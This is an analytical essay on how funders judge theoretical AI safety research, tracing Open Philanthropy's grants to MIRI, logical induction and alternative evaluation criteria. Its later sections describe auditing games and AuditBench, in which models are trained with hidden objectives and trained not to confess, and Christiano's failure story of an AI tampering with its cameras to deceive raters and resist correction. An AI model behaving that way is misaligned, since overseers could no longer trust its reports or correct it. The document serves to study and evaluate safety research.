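MIRI had expected unfavorable reviews. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016), Nate Soares, then its executive director, published the forecasts he had made beforehand. He had given one paper a 20% chance of being called good by an outside reviewer, and another, on learning from answers that arrive late, an 8% chance. He had also written that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the second paper's result incorrect, but a reviewer found gaps in its main proof, and MIRI had to publish clarifications.

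MIRI also warned that, without much more time for discussion, reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. If so, their opinions are weak evidence about the research, but a funder then has little to rely on except MIRI's own word. A critic made this point in the comments on *MIRI update and fundraising case* (2016), noting that Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before and that Dewey still wasn't convinced. Soares blamed a misunderstanding. He had chosen two of the papers because each solved half of the same problem, in ways that were hard to combine, and he had not expected anyone to give much weight to either alone.

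### What logical induction does

The attempt to combine those halves led to the unpublished result, logical induction. It got the least outside scrutiny because MIRI had asked for confidentiality and not written it up. Only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it, after a presentation. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) then described it in full in *Logical Induction*.

Ordinary probability theory does not allow for logical uncertainty. A reasoner who follows its laws must be at least as sure of a belief's consequences as of the belief itself. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from arithmetic, so the reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. No person or computer can meet this standard, because working out consequences takes time.

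Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 30% means traders can buy or sell a share for 30 cents. A slow process of deduction proves theorems one by one, which settles what the shares are worth. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

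Suppose the reasoner sets a price of 30 cents for a share in "this digit of π is a 7", for one distant digit after another. If about a tenth of the digits are 7s, a trader who sells a share in each will collect 30 cents every time and pay out an average of 10 cents. After 1,000 digits the trader is about $200 ahead, and the profits keep growing. If the price were 5 cents, a trader could profit by buying instead. The price therefore has to settle near 10 cents, unless there is a quick way to predict the digits.

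Prices also have to be consistent with logic. Suppose a program can output 0 or 1 but not both, and the reasoner prices each possibility at 70 cents. A trader who sells one share of each collects $1.40 and owes at most $1. If the reasoner repeats this mistake on program after program, the trader's profits again have no limit. A logical inductor must therefore learn to keep the two prices from adding up to much more than $1, even before anyone has run the program.

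Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can do all this. Roughly, it simulates a growing list of traders and sets each day's prices so that the traders together gain almost nothing. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) states the theorem for any process of deduction. But the algorithm is extremely inefficient, and the proofs guarantee good behaviour only eventually, with no useful limit on how long that takes. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It did not improve any AI system of the time, so it would have failed a performance gate.

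### The standard Open Philanthropy applied

Open Philanthropy asked the outside reviewers whether the arguments were reasonable, whether the results were new, how hard they were to get, and how much they improved the understanding of reasoning with limited time. It asked its advisers how far the papers advanced MIRI's own agenda and how much more work of this kind would reduce the risk from AI. Open Philanthropy relied on expert judgement of quality and relevance, and did not require the papers to show a gain on an existing system.

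Some reviewers wanted a closer link to practice. The outside reviewer of the proof-checking paper noted that it used self-updating software as motivation but did not discuss "any case study", and recommended one as the next project. A reviewer of a paper on probabilities for logical statements wanted "concrete natural examples" where its algorithm gave sensible answers and earlier ones did not. Soares agreed that the lack of examples was a weakness. When the same reviewer objected that the algorithm would be far too slow, he replied that "we're not looking for practical algorithms". The existing ideal methods could not run on any computer, so to him even a very slow algorithm was progress.

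Asking for a worked example demands much less than asking for better performance. An example can show that a definition refers to something real, and a researcher can often produce one with pencil and paper.

One adviser came closer to requiring performance gains by offering double Q-learning as a model of good research. Q-learning, a popular way to train AI by trial and error, tends to overestimate how well actions will turn out. Double Q-learning corrects this, and it also improved the performance of modern systems. Soares agreed that such work was worth doing but expected machine learning researchers to do it without MIRI. He thought MIRI would add more by working on problems those researchers were likely to neglect. This is a strong reply to a performance requirement, because such a requirement favours the work that already has the most support elsewhere.

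In its final decision, Open Philanthropy also considered it a problem that MIRI's staff had very little hands-on experience with machine learning, because its intuition was that safety research works best alongside the most advanced systems. But it weighed this against other considerations. It was unsure of its own assessment, it had found few people qualified to judge the work, and Christiano, who had thought about such questions longest, tended to be the most optimistic of its advisers. It also gave MIRI credit for explaining the problem of aligning AI with human values early on, and wanted some people in the field to look for ways standard approaches could fail.

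Even after so much work, Open Philanthropy admitted that these considerations could justify anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year. A benchmark would have narrowed that range, but it wouldn't necessarily have made the answer more accurate.

The question about difficulty was the least useful for judging the research itself, because difficulty is mainly evidence of how able the researchers are. One reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results of the paper on late answers in a day or two, and Soares agreed that it was easy. Yudkowsky had warned before the review that methods people can use in a safe AI will probably have very simple cores, which reviewers will think they could have invented themselves. Still, a funder deciding whether to pay for more researchers has good reason to care how able they are.

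### The later grants

Open Philanthropy expected to reassess MIRI in depth after two years and to need a stronger case by then to renew its support. That case could rest on clearer evidence that the theory was relevant, impressive results from MIRI's newer machine learning research, or some other benefit. Open Philanthropy increased its support the next year.

| Year | General support for MIRI | Average per year | Main reason given |
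|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 for one year | $0.5 million | Possible high value, despite strong reservations |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 over three years | $1.25 million | A very positive review of logical induction |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 over two years | $1.33 million | The combined judgement of a committee |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 over two years | $3.85 million | The combined judgement of a committee |

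Some of these grants overlapped, so MIRI's total income from Open Philanthropy was higher in some years than the table suggests.

Open Philanthropy increased its funding in 2017 largely because one machine learning researcher, who had an outstanding reputation and an interest in safety, had reviewed logical induction very favourably. It had not previously found anyone of that standing who was so excited about MIRI's work. It said that it would not usually make such a grant for this reason alone, and the balance of its advisers' views still left it sceptical. But it was now more confident that the research had a real chance of proving extremely valuable. It was also less worried about seeming to endorse MIRI's approach, because it had since made several other grants in the field.

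Logical induction was no more practical in 2017 than in 2016, but Open Philanthropy more than doubled its support because a new judge had read the work. This shows how much expert review can depend on who the experts are. The critic who had commented on MIRI's fundraising post lost a $1,000 bet, made at even odds, that Open Philanthropy's next evaluation of the research would be no more favourable.

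The larger grants that followed are weaker evidence about agent foundations. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019), Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before and that a committee had set the amount. It gave the same explanation in 2020, when its support came to roughly 60% of MIRI's expected budget for two years, according to MIRI (2020). By then MIRI had turned mainly to new research directions that involved much more engineering, and general support could pay for either that work or agent foundations.

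### Dewey's doubts and Soares's answer

Dewey explained his reservations in a 2017 essay, writing that he knew of no case in which a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning had helped design a real AI system or fix a problem in one. His main examples of such descriptions, which Rice and Manheim quote, were AIXI, a model of a perfect agent with unlimited computing power, and Solomonoff induction, the ideal method of prediction behind it. He argued that if agent foundations research was likely to apply to advanced AI, some early results should already apply to current systems, especially if the two are similar.

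This is an argument from current systems, but Dewey used it as evidence, not as a requirement. He estimated about a 20% chance that mature agent foundations research would significantly help people build safe AI if they did little other safety research. He lowered this to about 10% after accounting for the alternatives. He still wanted to fund some of the work because few others would and he thought a 10% chance was worth having. He thought MIRI was already about the right size to show whether the research deserved more funding.

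Soares answered that AIXI had influenced practice so little because it mostly combined ideas the field was already using. He thought Bayes, Turing and Shannon were better precedents. Bayesian probability helps people understand why a machine learning method works, and he hoped a theory of logical uncertainty would be useful in the same way. He also gave an example of a small early choice that did lasting harm. In the early 1970s, the designers of the C programming language marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording its length, and the decision still causes security flaws.

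Soares expected a better understanding of reasoning to help with many failures at once, including some that nobody had foreseen, and he did not connect each open problem to a particular failure. People often defend basic science this way, and the argument may be right, but it gives a funder little to check as the work proceeds.

Dewey's evidence counts more against some of the four arguments for this research that Rice and Manheim collected than against others. It counts most against the hope for a theory that predicts any agent, since such a theory should eventually predict something about language models. Rice and Manheim could find no MIRI researcher who made this argument, though John Wentworth, another safety researcher, does. Dewey's evidence is weaker against the hope of building one safe agent from an exact theory, because that agent need not resemble current AI. Critics object to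 that hope for other reasons. Rohin Shah doubts that any theory of rationality will be precise enough to support the layers of theory and engineering that people would need to build on it, and Christiano has suggested that good reasoning may be inherently messy.

Lack of current use is even weaker evidence against the argument from deconfusion, because a clearer concept of agency can change which questions people ask without appearing in any program. Critics usually reply that machine learning research also reduces confusion, perhaps faster. The most modest argument is that the work helps explain some possible failures. This is the easiest to defend, but it can't justify giving agent foundations more money than other safety research. Even this argument has a critic in Wei Dai, who stopped working on decision theory partly because he worried it might advance AI capabilities.

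### What hindsight can and cannot show

In 2016, the advisers made their forecast conditional on deep learning leading to transformative AI by about 2036. Ten years later, that condition looks much more likely to hold, because deep learning produces the most capable AI systems. No leading laboratory has reported using logical induction to make one of these systems safer.

MIRI has also moved away from agent foundations research. In January 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. According to MIRI, the agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, left that June to work independently. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) quotes MIRI's explanation that it had grown "increasingly pessimistic about this type of work yielding significant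 results within the relevant timeframes".

That supports the advisers' judgement about timing, but MIRI did not conclude that they had been right to prefer other safety research. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI said it had become more pessimistic about solving the alignment problem in time by any route, and more hopeful about an international agreement to halt the most advanced AI development. A researcher can believe that a theory is necessary and still believe that nobody will finish it in time.

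Dewey instead preferred training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve, an idea he took largely from Christiano's writing. Training on human feedback has since become standard for chatbots. That success on current systems doesn't settle whether the approach will keep far more capable AI safe, which is what Dewey and Soares disagreed about.

The judges also helped bring about the future they predicted. Amodei and Olah later co-founded Anthropic, and Christiano helped develop training on human feedback. Their success shows that they understood where AI was heading, but it also drew talent and money toward the kind of research they favoured. Nobody knows what agent foundations would have produced with a similar share of talent and money, or even with the four to six researchers that the larger grant would have paid for in 2016.

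It is therefore too early to say whether Open Philanthropy's refusal of the larger grant was a false rejection, or whether the money it did give was a false acceptance. It is more useful to compare its decision with a performance gate, under which MIRI would have received nothing for this research in 2016. The favourable review of 2017 would have made no difference, because it was of an algorithm that nobody could use. By making a small grant, Open Philanthropy kept the work going and could change its mind when it learned more.

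### Recent calls for theoretical work

Funders in 2025 still invited theory, but they said more about which problems it should address. In February, Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas. Most involved experiments on language models, though one was the theoretical study of which solutions training tends to favour. Applicants first sent a statement of up to 300 words, so researchers could find out whether the funder was interested before producing any results.

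The UK AI Security Institute opened its Alignment Project that July with £15 million, offering grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The project's research agenda included complexity theory, game theory and learning theory alongside experimental work. A complexity theorist can rarely promise a better score on a current model, so a funder who invites such proposals has to judge them by other criteria.

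Both funders described the problems they cared about in advance, whereas MIRI had chosen its own and then had to persuade Open Philanthropy that they mattered. Describing problems in advance makes proposals easier to compare and makes it clearer to theorists what counts as relevant. But it puts research that looks for unnoticed problems at a disadvantage, because the funder's staff must already have recognised a problem as important.

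## Other ways to judge foundational research

A funder who stops requiring results on current systems still has to reject most proposals, and expert opinion alone left Open Philanthropy unsure how much to give MIRI. Researchers have proposed several more specific tests of the work itself and changes to how institutions select research. Each of these would also reject some good research and accept some bad research.

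### Predicting what a model will do

A good explanation of a model's behaviour should let people predict what the model will do when circumstances change. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested interpretability tools by this standard. Their automated system, CHIVE, ran language models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and looked for odd behaviour. It then edited the prompts to find the cause.

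In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). It wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, though the true range is 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after CHIVE renamed the two inputs to *a* and *b*. The model had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

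Karvonen and colleagues used such experiments to test interpretability tools. A second AI reads the original conversation and estimates the chance that a particular edit will change the behaviour. If a tool helps to explain the model, the second AI should predict better with it than without it. They tested three tools: sparse autoencoders (SAEs); the Anthropic method that describes a model's internal activity in words; and "activation oracles", which are language models trained to answer questions about that activity. None of the three improved the predictions for either of the models studied, whichever company's AI was predicting. The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never linked them as cause and effect. Sam Marks, who had defended SAEs against Google DeepMind's test, supervised the project.

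Google DeepMind's Neel Nanda concluded that SAEs are better at suggesting hypotheses than at testing them, and people often defend other interpretability tools on the same grounds. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which the Anthropic method had suggested why a model misbehaved. They found that in each case a language model could have guessed the cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

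Testing research by its predictions costs $1–2 for a full investigation and doesn't require anyone to improve a model. But this test would wrongly reject tools whose findings can't be checked by editing a prompt, such as whether a model recognised a test without saying so. Karvonen and colleagues accept this limit. They argue that if a tool fails when people can check its answers, they should trust it less when they can't. The test would also reject theorems about idealised agents, which yield no predictions about any existing model.

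Research can be wrongly accepted because a prediction can succeed without any insight into how the model works. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. The models improved a great deal, but a different model trained on the same data predicted those changes just as well, so the correct predictions were not evidence that a model can observe its own workings.

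### Finding a planted flaw

In an auditing game, researchers train a flaw into a model and ask other people to find it without telling them what it is. The organisers know what the flaw is, which is rarely the case when a flaw arises by itself. Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game in 2025, using a model whose hidden objective was to get high scores from its reward model, the program that rates answers during training. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the objective, partly by inspecting sparse autoencoder (SAE) components. In another technique from the game, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can reveal things it has learned to hide when it responds as the assistant.

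One model is a small sample. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 for *AuditBench*. They chose 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They trained the language model Llama 3.3 70B to have each behaviour, using either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. They then trained two versions of each model not to confess, one with a stronger method than the other. An AI investigator questioned each model, with or without an extra tool, and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. The investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

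| Investigator's equipment | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| A second AI that writes many openings for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| A second AI that prompts the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools needed no access to the model's internals. Five tools that did use the internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents, with the weaker training against confessing. They made little difference on models trained on conversations. SAEs gave little benefit on any kind of model. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce the right evidence but not help, because the investigator ignored the evidence, lost it among irrelevant output or failed to draw the conclusion. Success in an auditing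 game therefore depends on the investigator as well as the tool.

The result also depends heavily on how the flaw got into the model. Szablewski and colleagues used seven training methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but the quirk was still much easier to find in some models than in others. It was often hardest to find when the researchers mixed it into the model's original training data, which is closer to how real flaws arise.

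Karvonen and colleagues suggest that narrow training on one quirk leaves traces in the model's activity even when the conversation is about something else, so an investigator can look for concepts that don't belong there. Natural misbehaviour is usually caused by the conversation itself, so nothing looks out of place. A tool that detects only the traces of narrow training would pass an auditing game but miss real flaws, so accepting it would be a serious error. Judging research by such games would also mean rejecting any work on failures that nobody yet knows how to plant.

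### Solving the problem with unlimited computing power

MIRI's test is whether researchers can say how they would solve a problem if they had unlimited computing power. It illustrates this with Shannon's perfect chess player. Logical induction passes this test. A proposal that fails may contain a confusion that faster computers would not remove. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small organisation that Paul Christiano founded to do theoretical work, applies a similar standard to part of its agenda. ARC wants a mathematically precise way to score how good an AI's actions are, and would accept "even a slow and impractical one".

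The test can wrongly accept theories that never become usable, which was Daniel Dewey's complaint about AIXI, the model of a perfect agent. Less obviously, it can wrongly reject good work on problems that exist only because computing power is limited. With unlimited computing power, an engineer could check a network by running it on every possible input, and nobody would need interpretability or clever testing. The test can't separate good work on such problems from bad, because the unlimited version is trivial.

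### Searching for the worst case

Christiano explains in *My research methodology* that he judges a proposal by whether it survives a determined search for ways it could fail. He proposes a way of training AI, then tries to tell a plausible story in which the resulting system deliberately deceives people and resists correction. If he can tell one, he rejects the proposal, even if he thinks the story is unlikely. He also rejects proposals that would make the AI uncompetitive.

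Christiano's simplest example is an AI that predicts what its cameras will record if it follows a given plan. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plan with the highest rating. But a sufficiently capable AI might find a plan that tampers with the cameras in a way no viewer would notice. The false recording could look better than any real outcome, and the AI would then choose that plan. Christiano did not know whether this would ever happen, but it was consistent with everything he knew, so he looked for another method.

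The stories also have to withstand scrutiny. He objected to a later proposal by imagining an AI that understood the world only by simulating it atom by atom. Its predictions could be excellent, yet people could learn nothing from them about the things they care about. He then noticed that this was impossible because the simulation would have to include the AI's own computer. The objection still held when he replaced the atoms with a coarser but still alien description of the world.

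Judging safety methods by whether someone can tell a story of how they fail would rule out training on human feedback, which companies use in nearly every chatbot. Critics say the stories rely on AI that thinks in unrealistically simple ways. Christiano answers that a safety method that fails on simple thinking is unlikely to work on complicated thinking. But a method that fails in a story could still be good enough in practice, because real networks never learn the worst thing they could. This approach is also likely to accept bad methods when the search for failure stories is weak. Christiano says the stories get easier to tell as a proposal becomes more detailed, so a proposal can survive by being vague.

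He doesn't treat the method as a substitute for experiments. He thought there was around a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only experiments mattered, so he wanted theory and applied work to go on at the same time.

### ARC's estimator

ARC's later work is a useful test case because it is theoretical but has produced a working algorithm. Suppose a model does something catastrophic on one input in a million. Testers who try 100,000 random inputs have a 90% chance of finding no failures. ARC wants to estimate the failure rate from the numbers inside the network, without first observing a failure.

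So far it can do something much more modest. Take a simple kind of network, *f*, whose internal numbers, *θ*, are random, and inputs, *x*, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution. ARC's algorithm estimates the average output,

E[*f*(*x*)],

to a chosen accuracy with less computing than it would take to run the network on many random inputs and average the results. It starts with statistics that describe the inputs, such as their average and spread, calculates the same statistics for the first layer's output, and continues layer by layer. The accuracy is an average over random networks, so the estimate may be poor for a particular one.

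Training gives networks structure that random networks lack, and ARC needs a way to identify it. It does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example. Theorists rarely say in advance what would count against their work, but one ARC researcher writes that continued failure to find good examples in simple cases would be "a huge red flag", while finding them would be a huge win.

The worst-case method has already changed ARC's agenda. Most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from its code than from running it. If a trained network could be scrambled like that, studying the finished network would be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to watch the network during training, while its structure is forming. Someone who applied the worst-case method strictly would have rejected all study of finished networks for this reason, even though ordinary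 training may never scramble a network this way.

### Several architectures, and safety apart from capability

A finding is more likely to survive a change of paradigm if it already holds for several architectures, or basic network designs. ARC's principle is that every architecture has an estimator at least as good as random sampling, and its researchers work through the architectures one at a time. When Szablewski and colleagues repeated their experiments on a second family of models, their ranking of training methods by how easily tools could find the quirk did not consistently hold.

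This test would reject a discovery that holds only for transformers, even if transformative AI turned out to be a transformer. It would accept findings that hold for every existing network because of a shared feature, such as gradual training on huge amounts of data, that a brain-like system might lack. It would also accept truths too general to be useful.

Reviewers could also keep a performance requirement but count only improvements on safety metrics that don't rise with general capability, as the work of Ren and colleagues suggests. Better calibration would count, for example, but greater accuracy would not. This would prevent the most common false acceptance, where research passes only because it made a model more capable. But a metric could still be flawed in other ways, and nearly every theorem would fail this requirement, as it would an ordinary performance requirement.

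### Changing how institutions choose

Reviewers usually combine several criteria into a single ranking. Lotfi and colleagues propose ranking papers separately on each criterion and accepting the best from each list. Suppose a conference scores papers out of ten for novelty and for benchmark results. If it averages the scores, a paper with 9 for novelty and 2 for benchmark results gets 5.5 and loses to one with 6 for both. With separate rankings, the first paper would be accepted for its novelty, but the second might rank too low on both lists to get in.

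Separate rankings also help when reviewers share a bias. Lotfi and colleagues argue that busy reviewers put too much weight on whatever is easy to check, such as a benchmark score. Adding reviewers doesn't cure this. If each reviewer's error has variance *σ*² and any two reviewers' errors have correlation *ρ*, the average of *n* reviewers has an error variance of

*σ*²(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*).

If reviewers' errors are independent, averaging four reviewers' scores cuts the error variance to a quarter of one reviewer's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four scores cuts the variance only to 62.5%, and no number of reviewers can bring it below half.

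They also want institutions to treat disagreement among reviewers as information. A proposal with marks of 9, 9, 1 and 1 has the same average as one with four 5s, but it may be challenging an assumption that only some reviewers hold. Logical induction divided reviewers like this, and one enthusiastic reviewer changed Open Philanthropy's decision. This approach can wrongly accept bad proposals that have a friend on the panel, and it doesn't help work that every reviewer underrates for the same reason.

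Two further proposals, long grants and venues with their own standards of progress, would protect work over a longer period. The journal TMLR already comes close to being such a venue, since it judges papers on correctness and significance without requiring novelty or a benchmark gain. Lotfi and colleagues would also reward papers that disprove a field's assumptions without offering a replacement. Long grants suit slow projects like Diesel's engine, but they keep money in failing projects for longer.

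### What funding lotteries have achieved

When reviewers can't tell which of several good proposals is best, a funder can choose among them by lottery. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists the European Research Council, the British Academy, the Volkswagen Foundation and the Health Research Council of New Zealand among the funders that have done so. Most set a minimum standard and choose at random from the proposals that meet it.

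The theoretical case for funding lotteries is partly that they waste less effort. In an ordinary competition, researchers have to put more work into their proposals as money gets scarcer, and most of that work wins no funding. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (2018) argues that a lottery avoids this. Researchers compete only to enter the draw, and entry is worth less when there are fewer awards, so they spend less time trying to get in. Its authors knew of no real-world comparison between the two systems then.

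After the first year of its lottery trial, the British Academy reported that awards had gone to a more diverse group of people and institutions, according to *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024). *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) cites a study of a German funding programme that held its lottery before peer review, a change associated with a higher share of women and a lower estimated cost. These results are encouraging on fairness and cost, but they don't establish that lotteries fund better research, which would take many years to measure, and none of them concerns AI safety.

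Under the usual design, there is also a risk that a proposal that is better in every respect will lose the draw to one that barely met the standard. A funder can avoid this by accepting the clearly best proposals outright and drawing lots only among those it can't rank. Even then, a lottery only stops a shared prejudice from deciding close cases; it doesn't identify valuable work. The result still depends on the standard for entry, and if that standard is a benchmark gain, proposals must still show results on current systems to be considered.

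### Two projects under every criterion

The table applies the criteria to ARC's estimator and to sparse autoencoders.

| Criterion | ARC's estimator | Sparse autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Performance gate | Fails, as it improves no model in use | Mostly fails, as simpler tools tend to do better |
| Correct predictions | Passes for random networks only | No help in the exam by Karvonen and colleagues |
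| Planted flaw | Cannot attempt it yet | Helped in the 2025 game, but little in AuditBench |
| Unlimited computing power | Uninformative, as the problem would disappear | Uninformative, for the same reason |
| Worst-case search | Unresolved for trained networks | Fails, as an SAE can lose information about harmful intent |
| Several architectures | Partly passes, with more still to try | Usable on many models, but no help on either model in the exam |
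| Safety measure independent of capability | Fails for now | No clear gain |
| Separate rankings | Could win on rigour | Could have won on novelty when new |
| Lottery | Could enter | Could enter |
| Reviewer disagreement | Likely, over whether it will extend to trained networks | Yes, as Nanda and Marks drew different conclusions from the same test |
| Protected venue or long grant | Good candidate, as the hardest step remains | Weaker candidate, after years of well-supported work |

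The two projects look almost alike if they are judged only by whether they improve current systems, but the other criteria separate them. SAEs have been fairly tested for usefulness many times and have mostly fallen short. ARC's estimator has hardly been tested, and nearly all the doubts about it concern whether it can work on trained networks. A funder could support it for a fixed period and ask ARC to fully understand one small trained network, which would test the estimator without requiring any existing system to perform better.

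### Covering different assumptions about future AI

The best criterion depends on what later AI will be like. If it arrives soon and resembles today's models, predictions and auditing games are the best guides. If it is a different kind of neural network, results that hold across architectures are worth more. If it resembles the brain, as Steven Byrnes expects, the worst-case method may be one of the few that still apply. A funder who is unsure can support some work suited to each possibility.

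The invented funder with money for 25 projects illustrates the tradeoff. Suppose there is a 70% chance that later systems resemble current ones, in which case 7 of the 25 proposals that pass the gate matter. Otherwise none of those 25 matter, but 5 of a second list of 25, chosen by other criteria, do. If the funder spends everything on the first list, it supports an average of 4.9 projects that matter, with a 30% chance of supporting none. If it picks 15 at random from the first list and 10 from the second, the average drops to about 3.5, but so does the chance of supporting none, to about 2%.

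So a funder who only wants the largest expected number of useful projects shouldn't choose a portfolio. A portfolio makes sense if the first few useful projects matter much more than the later ones. That is plausible for safety, because the worst outcome is to reach a dangerous new kind of AI that nobody has thought about. A whole field can also diversify more easily than one small funder, who may do better to specialise in whatever other funders neglect.

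### When machines can prove theorems

Reviewers of theory have traditionally asked whether a result is correct, how hard it was to get, and whether it matters. AI has changed the first two questions. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) writes that by December 2026 the most advanced systems had become superhuman at solving open mathematical problems.

OpenAI published the largest single batch of solutions on 6 October 2026, with results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the computing cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. It reports that 63% of the problems were fully solved, that another 27% were solved in special cases, and that 42% came with a complete proof that a computer can check. At those prices, a safety researcher with a precise conjecture can often find out within days whether it is true. Only 21% of the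 results were counterexamples, so AI is useful for building theories as well as for refuting them.

A computer can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person has to confirm that the statement means what the researchers intended. According to Leech and colleagues, nobody had done this for OpenAI's results four days after the release. This check matters more in safety, where a flawless proof that "the agent never resists shutdown" could use a definition of "resists" that leaves out the most dangerous ways of resisting.

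Making proofs easier to produce should speed up theoretical work, which weakens the objection that foundational research can't finish in time. The size of the speedup depends on how much of the time is spent on proofs. If a project needs six years to prove things and four to find the right definitions, even instant proofs would leave four years of work. Agent foundations researchers spend much of their effort on definitions, so they may gain less than mathematicians whose questions are already precise.

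The difficulty of a theorem has become a poor guide even to its author's ability, since the author may have paid a few hundred dollars for the proof. Reviewers can also no longer take a correct proof as evidence that someone thought the question was worth months of effort. And they have more papers to review. In October 2026, arXiv, the website where most AI researchers post their work, limited each author to two new submissions a month, after monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years.

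That leaves relevance, which is as hard to judge as ever. Many mathematicians have a similar worry about their own field. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that 28 Fields Medal winners signed an open letter in September warning that companies were using open problems as a benchmark and might close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues have since added their names. In *Slopocalypse*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit likewise calls solved problems a proxy for new understanding. According to Understanding AI, mathematicians will probably spend months learning what they can from the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

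None of this is a reason to ask for practical gains again. One of OpenAI's results is a faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation central to signal processing, but the improvement is so small that nobody expects to use it. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the new results, but thought that critics who kept raising this misunderstood how mathematics progresses. He expected that once people understood the ideas behind the proofs, they would use those ideas to do new things, some of practical value.

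AI can also help reviewers judge relevance indirectly. A reviewer who doubts an assumption can ask an AI to prove the theorem without it or find a counterexample. For the debate theorems of Lechner and colleagues, for example, a reviewer could vary how often the judge errs and whether the errors follow a pattern. Someone still has to choose which assumptions to vary, but a result that survives many such changes is more likely to hold for an unknown future system than one that depends on a single convenient assumption.

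### Whether looser criteria let in worthless work

The main objection to all these alternatives is that they make it too easy to find some standard by which a project looks good. Suppose a worthless proposal has a 20% chance of passing each of six independent tests. Its chance of passing at least one is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%, so about 66 of the 90 worthless proposals in the invented pile of 100 would get through. Applicants can also have AI write many versions of a paper until one passes.

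That argument is decisive against funding every project that passes at least one test, but it doesn't apply to the proposal from Lotfi and colleagues, which takes only the best work from each ranking. The number of places stays fixed, so a weak project has to beat others on the same criterion. A funder can make this stricter by having applicants name their criterion in advance, so that those who promised a prediction can't later claim credit for elegance.

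Lotfi and colleagues concede that nobody can reliably tell a neglected good idea from one that deserves neglect. They answer that protected work must still excel at something, such as rigour or conceptual clarity, and that protection should last for a limited time, followed by a review of what the work produced. The time limit conflicts with their own historical examples. Backpropagation and neural translation each took more than fifteen years to succeed, so a five-year limit would have expired long before either did. A time limit works only if researchers can renew their support by showing another kind of progress, such as a sharper definition, a failed counterexample or a result for a new architecture.

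Funders also have to consider how much time and money each evaluation takes. Dewey spent about 100 hours on MIRI's agenda, which a funder can't do for every applicant, whereas a CHIVE investigation costs about as much as a cup of coffee. It makes sense to use cheap tests wherever they apply and save expert time for theory, where such tests are mostly unsuitable. Some worthless projects will still get funded, but if places are limited and grants start small, each mistake wastes a known amount of money. If every funder rejects a valuable idea, the field may lose years.
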